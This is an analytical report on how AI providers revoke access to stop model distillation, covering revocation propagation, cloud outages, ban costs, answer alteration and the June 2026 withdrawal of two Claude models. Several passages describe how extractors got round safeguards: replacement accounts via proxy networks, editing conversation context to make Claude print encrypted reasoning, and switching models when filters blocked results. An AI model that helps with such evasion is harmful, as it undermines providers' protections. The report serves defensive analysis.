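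The remaining method is to push a notice to the servers when something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a common format, known as CAEP, for sending such notices between cooperating companies. A "session revoked" notice identifies the session, user, device or organisation to cut off. It can include separate explanations for administrators and the user, which would be more helpful than a bare 401 error. The format covers "human or robotic users", so it could apply to a program that calls a model.

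Microsoft's version, called continuous access evaluation, became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft aims for notices to take effect almost immediately but warns that they may take up to 15 minutes. Without them, Microsoft says, its Azure DevOps service for software teams may take up to an hour to detect a deleted account.

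Microsoft can revoke tokens by notice, so it lets them last up to 28 hours in programs that support these notices. Programs then renew tokens less often, but if a notice is missed, the user could keep access for more than a day instead of an hour. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. Microsoft limits the risk by keeping the one-hour default for programs that don't support notices.

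| Method | Longest delay | Main cost | If the central service or notice fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central check on every request | Close to zero without caching | One lookup per request | Servers can't tell who has permission |
| Short-lived tokens | One token lifetime (an hour by default at Microsoft) | Constant renewals | Customers lose access as their tokens expire |
| Pushed notices | Up to 15 minutes at Microsoft | Every server must receive and obey the notices | Revoked customers keep access until their tokens expire (up to 28 hours at Microsoft) |

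The central check seems to suit AI models better than most services. A lookup takes a few milliseconds, which matters for a web page but hardly matters for an answer that takes a model several seconds to write. A provider could keep a copy of the list in each region, update the copies with pushed notices, and let servers save results for only a few seconds.

### Answers in progress, batches and cloud companies

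A server normally checks permission when a request arrives, so a revocation may not interrupt an answer that the model is already writing. Microsoft describes a similar gap in Office, where someone who loses access while editing a document with others may be able to continue until they close the document or the program. Under certain location policies the limit is an hour, which an administrator can reduce to 15 minutes.

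A hosted model's server could cut off answers already in progress when an account is revoked, either by rechecking permission every few seconds while it sends an answer or by keeping a list of open connections and closing that account's. This would help little against distillation, since each open connection gives the extractor at most the rest of one answer. It would matter more if an answer took an hour or if a single answer could reveal something dangerous.

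Batch jobs leave a bigger gap. Many providers let customers submit a file of thousands of requests for the servers to process later. If the system checks the key only when the file arrives, an extractor can submit a large batch, lose the account an hour later and still have the work done. The provider should check the account again before starting each request, and once more before releasing the results, so that answers already produced don't reach the extractor.

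Cancelling a batch also requires contact with the machines running it. When a data centre in London lost power in October 2026, Google Cloud (2026) reported that jobs there did not respond to cancellation requests until the site was back. A revocation order could be delayed in the same way if a region lost its connection to the central record but kept working. The servers there could be set to stop accepting requests after a certain time without an update, but this could cut off honest customers whenever the connection fails.

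If the customer bought access through a cloud company, the model's developer may control neither the key nor the servers. It then has to ask the cloud company to revoke access. The cloud company may want to review the evidence first, so this step can take much longer than any technical one. OpenAI needed such help from outside providers against the July campaign. The two companies can save time by agreeing in advance who may send an order, what evidence must come with it and how quickly the cloud company will respond.

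CAEP notices could carry these orders. A developer could also use CAEP's "risk level change" notice, which rates risk as low, medium or high, to pass on a suspicion without demanding a revocation. But the companies would first have to check that they support the same notices. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which sets minimum features for systems that exchange CAEP notices, describes uses for revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but not for risk levels.

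### How many requests a delay costs

If an extractor sends requests at a steady rate, the number it gets through before losing access is

requests lost = rate × (detection time + propagation delay)

At the peak of the July campaign, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching requests in two days, or about 333 an hour. At that rate, each minute of propagation delay would let through about six requests, and the 23 minutes in Leon's slowest trial would let through about 128. OpenAI fully disrupted the campaign four days after the peak began. Four days at the peak rate would be about 32,000 requests. The real number was probably lower, since traffic must have fallen after the busiest two days, but the delay in detection still let through far more requests than the propagation delay could have.

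A faster campaign gets more requests through during both delays, but the ratio between the two totals stays the same. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day is about 2,100 a minute, so a 23-minute delay would let through about 48,000, while taking a day to detect the campaign would let through nearly 3 million. A provider that wants to reduce its losses should usually spend on faster detection first.

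The formula assumes that every request succeeds until the revocation reaches the last server. In Leon's trials from the United States and Europe, only about half of requests succeeded during propagation, which would halve the loss in that period. But an extractor can repeat a failed request until it reaches a server that still accepts the key.

Propagation delay matters more when detection is fast. If a classifier flagged an account within a minute and software revoked its access immediately, a 16-minute delay would account for most of the loss. The delay also matters when the extractor needs only a few requests, as with the $20 of queries that exposed a layer of ada, or speeds up after noticing that some requests have started to fail.

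A key that can create other keys is especially dangerous. Leon cites research by Eduard Agavriloae on Amazon's cloud, where deleted access keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials that would survive the deletion of the old ones. To prevent this, a provider could block the whole account from creating new keys before revoking the existing ones, then check for any created in between.

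### Three outages

A system that delivers a revocation everywhere in seconds can deliver a mistake just as fast. On 12 June 2025, a faulty change to the policy data Google Cloud uses to manage customers' usage limits disrupted its services worldwide. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within those limits. Revocation depends on this kind of program. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report.

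Google had added a feature to Service Control two weeks earlier and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because no existing policy used the new code. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

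The feature came with a "red button" to turn it off. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. Google didn't post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system for posting notices.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traced the next outage to a file for detecting bots. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to respond quickly to new bots. A change in database permissions added duplicate entries to the file, which normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic. The software had room for 200, and when the list grew past that limit, the newer version of the software failed and visitors got error pages.

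The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who were blocking bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. An extraction detector could fail in the same way and flag every customer at once. If its flags triggered revocation automatically, the provider would accidentally revoke every customer's access worldwide.

Cloudflare's staff had trouble finding the cause. At first only part of the database produced bad files, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed as good and bad files alternated. The company's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team suspected an attack. The errors began shortly before 11:30, core traffic was mostly flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

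A kill switch set off Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually rolling out protection against a newly discovered vulnerability when they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't work with the change. They didn't need the tool, so they turned it off with the kill switch for malfunctioning rules. That switch is controlled through a system that reaches every server within seconds.

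The switch skipped the rule as intended. A later piece of code in the older software then looked for the rule's results, found nothing and failed. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. Staff followed the written procedure and had used the switch several times, but never on this type of rule. The failure affected customers with about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted 25 minutes. The system's speed also helped the repair, because the correction spread in only about a minute.

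Withdrawing a model could expose the same kind of bug. A billing program might look up the withdrawn model's price, find no entry and crash, taking down other models that share the program. The global revocation control is particularly likely to have hidden bugs because the provider will rarely use it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) nevertheless strongly defends kill switches, arguing that every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and that its operators then need ways to change it while it is running.

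AI services have had similar failures. On 27 February 2026, a change to the settings of a safety filter used by all Gemini models on Google's cloud caused errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Many customers received error 429, which normally means the customer has sent too many requests, so some may have assumed Google was limiting them.

### Staged rollout and rehearsal

After its two outages, Cloudflare slowed the rollout of changes to its settings. It already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees and then free customers, but changes to settings reached the whole network at once, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). It has since built Snapstone, a system that releases these changes gradually, monitors for errors and automatically reverses a change if errors appear. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that most of its internal changes to settings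 now go out this way.

The same caution would do an AI provider little harm when it revokes a large network of accounts. Suppose it applies the revocation to 1% of its servers, then to 10%, half and all of them, at five-minute intervals, reaching the last servers after 15 minutes. At OpenAI's peak rate, at most about 83 requests would get through in that time, even if the extractor always found a server that had not yet applied the revocation. At Alibaba's, about 31,000 would get through, or roughly 1% of the day's total.

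Rolling out each revocation in stages would be excessive, since a large provider may revoke thousands of keys a day and an error in one record should affect only one customer. However, blank fields in a single policy brought down Google's service everywhere. The provider therefore needs to check each record before sending it out, and its servers need to skip any record they can't read instead of crashing.

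Automatic revocation also needs a limit on how many accounts one order can affect. Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February to a change meant to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses from its service. The company had been replacing such manual steps to make its network safer. A provider could have its software stop and wait for a person's approval whenever an order matches many more accounts than the investigators expected.

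Sometimes a provider can't wait 15 minutes, for example if a newly discovered flaw is exposing a valuable secret. It then has to accept the risk of changing everything at once, and can reduce that risk only by practising beforehand. It could, for example, withdraw a little-used model from every region, check that the other models still work, and then restore it. A test on a separate copy of the system would be safer but might miss problems that appear only with real customers' traffic.

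Staff also need to be able to reach the controls. During both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, its own security systems blocked some employees from tools they needed, and some tools failed because they ran on the network that was down. The company later set up backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using them. An AI company whose engineers use its own model to investigate problems could have the same trouble when it withdraws that model.

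### If the permission check fails

A provider also has to decide whether a server that can't check permission should let requests through (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). After the June outage, Google planned to make Service Control fail open, so that requests would still get through if one of its checks broke.

If the check for revoked accounts fails open, revoked customers may get back in. In an hour, a campaign like the one OpenAI disrupted could send another 333 requests or so. Failing closed would deny the model to every honest customer for that hour, which would almost certainly do more harm. But letting through requests with no valid key would be much worse than letting revoked customers back in, because anyone could then use the model without paying. Each check therefore needs its own rule for whether to fail open or closed.

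Cloudflare now prefers a compromise it calls "fail stale", in which a server keeps using the last settings that worked and fails open or closed only if it has no usable old settings. For a provider, this would mean using the last good list of revoked accounts. Accounts on that list would stay cut off and honest customers would keep their access, but newer revocations would be delayed.

If the provider has withdrawn a whole model because it believes the model is dangerous, servers should refuse requests for that model whenever they cannot confirm its status, even if they fail open for everything else. Otherwise, returning to an old list could switch the model back on. Removing the model's weights from the machines that run it would give stronger protection, although restoring the model would then take longer.

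An extractor might try to make the check fail, for instance by flooding it with requests. Lodderstedt and colleagues warned of such attacks against the revocation endpoint of an OAuth service. If the system always fails open, an extractor could keep its access this way, so the provider would have to limit how many requests any one sender can make to the check.

### Restoring access

Restoring access can take longer than removing it. When an administrator disables a Microsoft user's account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. A provider that restores access after a mistaken revocation should tell the customer about any such delay. Otherwise, the complaint sorter's owners may think the correction has failed and change settings that were fine.

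Restoring everyone at once can cause a second outage. In June 2025, after Google turned off the faulty feature, the copies of Service Control in its largest regions restarted together and overloaded the database they read from. Recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer control panel between 14:40 and 15:30, after the main repair.

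Programs can avoid such a rush with randomised exponential backoff, which Google said Service Control lacked. After its k-th failed attempt, a program waits for a random time between zero and b × 2ᵏ seconds, up to some maximum, where b is a short starting interval. With b at one second, the wait is at most 2 seconds after the first failure, 4 after the second and 32 after the fifth. The doubling reduces the load, and the randomness keeps the programs from all retrying at once. A provider can't make its customers' programs do this, so it should also let traffic back in gradually, as Google did after the power failure in London.

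The provider should test the restored settings before sending them everywhere. Cloudflare tried out an older version of its bot file, saw that it worked, and had a correct file on its whole network about six minutes later. Suspending keys at first instead of deleting them also helps, because an honest customer could then resume using them without having to replace them in every program.

Going back to an earlier list of revoked accounts, unlike going back to an earlier bot file, would restore access to everyone whose account the provider revoked after saving the list, including extractors it had good reason to cut off. The provider therefore needs a separate log of revocation orders, so that it can load the old list and reapply every later order except the faulty one before any traffic returns.

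## How well revocation stops extraction, compared with milder responses

Revoking an extractor's access stops new answers, but the extractor keeps every answer it has saved. Those may be enough to train a model in a narrow skill. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) improved a small model's accuracy on school maths by training it on a stronger model's answers to 5,231 problems. The Zhipu accounts that Anthropic found in June averaged about 2,800 exchanges each, so two of them could have collected that many answers.

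After a ban, the operator also knows that the provider has noticed something, and may be able to guess what it was by comparing the closed accounts with those still open. The provider can make this harder by waiting and closing many accounts at once, but some extractors then keep their access for longer.

### Replacement accounts

In February, Anthropic wrote that the proxy networks behind the campaigns had no single point of failure, because a new account replaced each banned one. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reported that by October these networks controlled hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, with false identities and stolen payment details. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported that when a provider blocks one route to a model, the extractors' systems automatically switch to another, such as a cloud company or an aggregator.

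Blocking the internet addresses that these networks use is also difficult. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that over 10,800 relay servers help users in China hide their identity from AI companies, although the headline gives the number as 80,000.

Bans can still make extraction more expensive. If a new account costs c dollars, sends r requests an hour and survives for T hours, an operator who wants N answers needs N / (rT) accounts, which cost

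cN / (rT)

The table shows how much the accounts needed to collect a million answers would cost, at an illustrative price of $5 each. The operator may also have to pay for the answers.

| Account survives for | Requests per hour | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 100 | 42 | $210 |
| Two hours | 100 | 5,000 | $25,000 |
| Two hours | 10 | 50,000 | $250,000 |

Faster bans reduce T, usage caps reduce r, and identity checks increase c, so their effects multiply. If an identity check raised the price of an account to $50, the cost in the last row would be $2.5 million. Without a cap, an operator who expects to lose each account within two hours can send requests faster and cancel much of the ban's effect.

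Even the strictest case in the table would not have stopped Moonshot. With the 5,380 accounts it used to relay its customers' requests, it could still have sent about 108,000 requests, a little over a third of the number it actually sent.

### Chat logs from ordinary users

An extractor can also do without an account by buying logs of other people's conversations, as Anthropic said SenseTime did. If the provider traces the logs to an app that saved them, it can revoke the app's access and stop new logs from that source. But the seller keeps its copies, and the app's honest users lose the service.

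Bought logs are probably less useful than answers to prompts the extractor wrote itself, because the buyer can't choose the questions. A laboratory that wants to fix a weakness in its model's coding would have to sort through many conversations about unrelated topics, such as recipes and holiday plans. The provider's best defence may be to keep as much as possible of what a distiller wants, especially readable hidden reasoning, out of customers' records.

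### Responses short of a ban

A provider that suspects extraction can leave the account open and restrict what it gets. The table compares the main options with a ban.

| Response | Effect on extraction | Cost to honest users | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts | Stops it until replacements are ready | Loss of all access after a mistake | Which accounts the provider has detected |
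| Blocking single requests | Stops only those requests | Some failed requests | Which prompts fail |
| Usage caps | Slow down each account | Delays for busy customers | The size of the cap |
| Identity checks | Make replacement accounts more expensive | Extra paperwork and less privacy | Which documents the provider accepts |
| Charging for blocked requests | Makes trial and error expensive | Bills for requests blocked by mistake | Little beyond the block itself |
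| Tying hidden reasoning to its session and account | Makes reasoning harder to extract or reuse | Changes to some software | A rule that is already public |
| Altering answers | Makes them less useful for training | Worse answers without an explanation | Little, unless the operator tests the answers |

Blocking a request gives an extractor the fastest feedback, because it shows within seconds that a particular prompt doesn't work, whereas a ban may come days after the request that caused it. According to CNN Chile, one laboratory ran a test of 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for getting Claude's reasoning. A provider that blocks requests therefore also needs a way to limit the number of attempts.

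A block can also send the extractor elsewhere. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 for its GLM-5.3 model. When Zhipu found that Fable's safeguards were spoiling the results, it switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable downloadable model so far at cybersecurity. The safeguards seem to have protected Fable without preventing the outcome Anthropic feared. A ban would have had the same weakness, since Anthropic could not have cut Zhipu off from the other laboratory's model.

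Blocks are easier to justify for requests in a dangerous field such as cybersecurity than for ordinary requests. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mathematician and a distiller who both ask for a proof. Leaving out steps would make the answer worse for both, so the researchers want providers to develop defences that judge groups of related requests in real time.

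Charging for blocked requests limits trial and error. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and one in 500 succeeds. Charging for blocked attempts raises the cost of each success from one cent to $5. However, this does little to deter an operator who pays with stolen cards, and it could be unfair to the firm with the complaint sorter. If the "reasoning" field in its template triggered the classifier, the firm could pay for 10,000 requests and get no answers.

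Identity checks happen before any extraction. Anthropic has tightened its checks for the types of account that distillers abused most, such as educational accounts. But every honest applicant has to go through the check, and an operator with good false documents may still pass it.

### Tying reasoning to one conversation and account

Claude's API sends customers Claude's hidden reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software can't read it but returns it with the next message so that Claude has the full context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning.

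Anthropic's API now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a piece of reasoning are the same as when Claude produced it. If they have changed, the API returns an error. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account. On Fable 5.1 and three other models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation among them.

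This makes replacement accounts less useful than the ones they replace. It may also have made older accounts more valuable to extractors, although older accounts have no advantage on Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. If another account sends the reasoning, the API drops it and continues without an error. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move saved transcripts to new accounts after a ban. A ban can therefore make saved reasoning useless if the extractor hasn't yet decrypted it, which is probably as close as a provider can get to recalling data. The rule also protects reasoning in logs that ordinary users sell to a vendor.

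Honest developers have to change some of their software. Many programs shorten the older parts of a long conversation, add reminders or change the available tools midway, and any of these changes can trigger the error. A developer can tell the API to drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude answers without it and may use many more tokens. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix and offers other ways to make the common changes.

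The restriction doesn't protect Claude's visible answers or the visible summaries of its reasoning. In tests on small models, Javaheri and colleagues found that these could be about as useful as the full reasoning once the extractor had trained its model further.

### Altered answers

The September advisory recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a provider could limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct information by different routes, or make the style inconsistent. It could also send a suspect's requests to a weaker model without saying so.

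The main advantage of altering answers over a ban is secrecy. An operator who doesn't know about the alteration has no reason to open new accounts, and may spend money training a model on poor data. The advisory also says extractors systematically test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so the secret may not last.

Researchers have developed ways to make answers less useful for training. Kolter and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how a model chooses each token. A model normally gives every possible next token a score and tends to choose tokens with high scores. Their method uses

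new score = ordinary score + λ × h

where h estimates how much the token would harm a model trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the effect. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. A smaller stand-in model supplies the estimates, because the provider can't see the extractor's model.

At one strength, this method of altering answers cut the accuracy of a model trained on them by about 40%, while the original model's own accuracy fell by about 20%. But Libon and colleagues found that much of the protection depended on how many requests the extractor could make. At the three mildest strengths, the protection almost disappeared when the extractor could send twice as many requests as it had questions. Bans and usage caps limit the number of requests, so altering answers is likely to work better with them. Libon and colleagues also warn that a provider that tests its defence only against a weak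 extractor may get a false sense of security and neglect better defences.

The altered reasoning can also look strange. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman and colleagues (2026) describe broken sentences and long repetitions, which reduce users' trust and help extractors identify the altered text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example of the model switching languages partway through its reasoning about an English question. A provider that checked only whether the final answers were correct could miss these problems. Both papers propose cleaner methods.

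### Customers wrongly suspected

Secretly altering answers can harm an honest customer who doesn't know anything is wrong. Belo's staff noticed their suspension immediately, complained in public and had their accounts back after 15 hours. If a provider secretly sent the complaint sorter's requests to a weaker model, the firm might notice only that more complaints were going to the wrong department. It would probably blame its own instructions and spend days rewriting them.

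Altered answers could therefore harm a customer for much longer than a revocation would. In the earlier example, wrongly revoking the small firm's access cost it $5,000. If altered answers cost the firm only $50 a day, its losses would pass that amount after 100 days. Customers can't appeal against something they don't know about, so no appeal would end the harm, and the provider would stop learning about its mistakes.

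One reply is that the provider should alter answers only when it is nearly certain. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the advice as applying to requests judged malicious with high confidence. The advisory's summary uses the weaker word "suspected", and Help Net Security reports that the agencies would allow secret use of a weaker model on suspicion alone. The difference matters because 53% of the accounts that the detector flagged in the earlier example were honest. Human review reduced that to about 6%, which would still leave about 500 honest customers with altered answers, possibly for months.

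Some alterations to a model's answers are harmless for some customers. A program that sorts complaints and uses only the department name from each answer wouldn't be affected by a different style of explanation. A student or an accountant who needs to follow the reasoning would be worse off even if the final answer was correct, and a weaker model will get some final answers wrong. A provider could exempt hospitals and other customers for whom a wrong answer would be dangerous, set an end date for each alteration, and have someone review the case before extending the alteration.

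In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require the provider to suspect anyone, so it avoids the objection for most customers. A language model generates text partly at random, and the random choices for different requests are normally independent. The method links these choices for similar questions from different accounts. Each account still gets answers with exactly the usual probabilities, but an extractor who combines answers from many accounts gets a less varied collection. In tests on images, maths and code, models trained on such collections performed substantially worse.

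The extractor then has the same problem as a provider combining evidence from related accounts, because 100 answers that depend on each other provide less information than 100 independent ones. It could avoid this by collecting everything through one account, but the provider could then detect the high volume or slow the collection with a usage cap. A lawful reseller's 100 shops would each get normal answers. Of the ways to alter answers described here, this one seems the easiest to justify, although it doesn't protect against a patient extractor using a single busy account.

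Some providers already change what all their customers see. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic's API secretly added made-up tool descriptions to some sessions and summarised the reasoning between the model's actions. OpenAI also shows customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. When a rule is public and applies to everyone, customers can at least consider it when they choose a provider.

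### Anthropic's results in October 2026

Anthropic reported on 12 October that, on early evidence, its new measures had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times quotes a more specific claim, that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning than before, which is the same range in percentage terms. A distiller would get ten times as much after a 90% fall as after a 99% fall.

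According to CNN Chile, extraction fell after Anthropic introduced its classifier for attempts to extract reasoning, and on some days the remainder was too small to measure. Anthropic also tied reasoning to the conversation and account it came from, and set stricter usage limits on accounts that kept trying. From 24 September, it charged for blocked requests in areas where its filters blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

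Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) says this happened "often", while CNN Chile and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* say only "sometimes". The difference matters because an operator who usually keeps an account for, say, two weeks and only occasionally loses one within two hours has little to worry about. The number of bans is also small compared with the hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts that the proxy networks controlled, though the networks may have used many of those to resell access rather than for distillation.

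The company said it had refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, but we can't tell how many exchanges this prevented without knowing their length. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, one trillion tokens would be 500 million exchanges, over three times as many as in Alibaba's whole campaign. At 50,000 tokens per exchange, which is possible in a long coding session, it would be only 20 million.

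The reduction of 90 to 99% covers the hidden reasoning that Anthropic estimates distillers took from its own platform. It doesn't show that they collected fewer ordinary answers. It also excludes extraction that Anthropic failed to notice, so a distiller who found a less conspicuous method would make the reduction look larger. Some distillers may have moved part of their work to other companies' models, as Zhipu did.

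Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences, and that it did not know how long they would work. It expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and asked other developers and cloud platforms to act too.

### What bans alone achieved

These results provide little evidence about how well bans work, because Anthropic was already banning distillers' accounts before it introduced the new measures. The 90 to 99% fall is relative to the extraction that continued despite those bans. For example, Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. This suggests that banning accounts at the earlier speed was not enough to stop a large operator, though Alibaba might have collected more without the bans.

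Faster bans may have contributed to the fall in October, but the total reduction doesn't show how much. For example, extraction would fall by 95% if the other measures cut it by 90% and faster bans halved the rest, or the other way round. A classifier that recognises attempts to extract reasoning can also help Anthropic find and ban the account sooner, so part of the benefit of a fast ban may be due to the classifier.

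A better test would compare similar campaigns that received different responses. When a provider detected a new cluster of accounts, it could decide at random whether to ban them immediately or block only the suspicious requests. It would then count the useful answers the operator obtained over the next month, including those from replacement accounts and, with other companies' help, from other providers.

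To test how well bans work, a provider would have to assign whole clusters of related accounts to each response, rather than single accounts. Suppose an operator has 100 accounts that each send 1,000 requests a day, and the provider bans 50 of them. If the operator moves the work to the other 50, the banned accounts fall to zero and the rest rise to 2,000 each. Comparing the two groups would make the ban look effective, although the operator still sends 100,000 requests a day.

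Such an experiment would be difficult because only a few large operators seem to be active and one of them may control several clusters. Many providers would also refuse to leave a known extractor's accounts open. They could instead vary how long they wait before banning, for example two hours for some clusters and a day for others, which would at least show how much speed matters.

Anthropic could learn from its existing records too. Radar Digital notes that the measures began at different times, so weekly figures for extracted reasoning, marked with the date of each change, would show which changes came just before the largest falls. Anthropic could also compare accounts opened shortly before and shortly after 31 August, since on some models only the newer ones had to keep their earlier context unchanged. That would help isolate the restriction's effect, unless distillers had heard about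 the date and stocked up on older accounts. Bans had no similar starting date, so Anthropic would need to compare how much each operator collected after fast bans and after slow ones.

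## The worldwide withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with an order that Anthropic said it could obey only by switching both models off. Data extraction did not trigger the withdrawal, but the case is relevant to it because it shows, almost hour by hour, how access to a popular commercial model is revoked globally in practice.

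Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and has strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests about cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
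| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells US officials about the way around the safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and set a 90-minute deadline |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's written directive arrives |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud company announces that it is revoking access too |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost Fable 5 |
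| 26 June | The government lets over 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

### The 90-minute deadline

The 90 minutes mentioned in press coverage were the notice Anthropic got, not the time the shutdown took. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 pm and told the company to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat". The models were still running when that deadline passed at 2:30 pm.

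The written directive came almost three hours later, at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, so the shutdown took at most about four hours and 40 minutes from the directive. IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timed 8:50 pm, but Anthropic may have started cutting off customers before or after posting it.

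The technical work could have been much faster. Anthropic's leaders were still talking to officials after they learned that the order was coming, and the company had to decide how to comply. In Leon's trials, the slowest deleted Google key took 23 minutes to stop working, so propagation delay probably accounts for only a small part of the time that passed that evening.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the company who said that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the deadline. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about the safeguards and officials didn't call the problem a national security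 threat until the afternoon.

### Amazon and other sellers

Anthropic could not complete the withdrawal alone, because cloud companies also sold the models. Amazon offered Fable 5 through its Bedrock service and through Claude Platform on AWS, according to AWS (2026). Google and Microsoft sold it too. Amazon posted a notice at 9:26 pm, 36 minutes after Anthropic's own. In the notice, which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces, Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

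Some customers had bought access through intermediaries. Netlify, which hosts websites, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to several AI models. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that Netlify first reported failing Fable 5 requests at 4:25 am on 13 June, 11 hours after the directive. The requests had probably been failing for most of the night. A Netlify customer who saw the errors at midnight would have had to find the explanation on Anthropic's site.

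Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back. Presumably it had stopped offering the model or just closed the notice. A customer who checked only Netlify's incident status would have wrongly concluded that Fable 5 was available again.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The directive required Anthropic to get a Commerce Department licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the directive did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

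The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. API keys and internet addresses don't show a user's nationality, and blocking requests from outside the United States would have missed foreign nationals inside the country.

Asking each American company to confirm that it was American would not have been enough either. Suppose 5% of workers at American firms are foreign nationals, spread at random. The chance that a firm with n workers has none is

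0.95ⁿ

which is about 8% for a firm of 50. More than nine in ten such firms would therefore have at least one person whom the order barred. The firm could have kept those workers away from the model, but only if it knew every program that used it. National Law Review (2026) warned that companies might have to control access through internal tools and autonomous agents as well as direct logins.

A product open to the public is an even harder case. The firm with the complaint sorter receives complaints from any customer and has no reason to know their nationality. It could hardly have settled in an evening whether using Fable 5 to read a foreigner's complaint would legally count as giving that person access.

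Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that customers would have to prove their citizenship, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). For the partial return on 26 June, the government instead listed approved organisations in an annex to its letter. Those organisations' foreign staff and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees no longer needed a licence, according to The State of AI. Anthropic then only had to check which organisation a request came from, as its servers already do for every API request.

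A list like that might have prevented much of the shutdown if it had existed on 12 June. But drawing one up takes time, and someone in government has to accept responsibility for each name on it.

### Who lost the models and what they could still use

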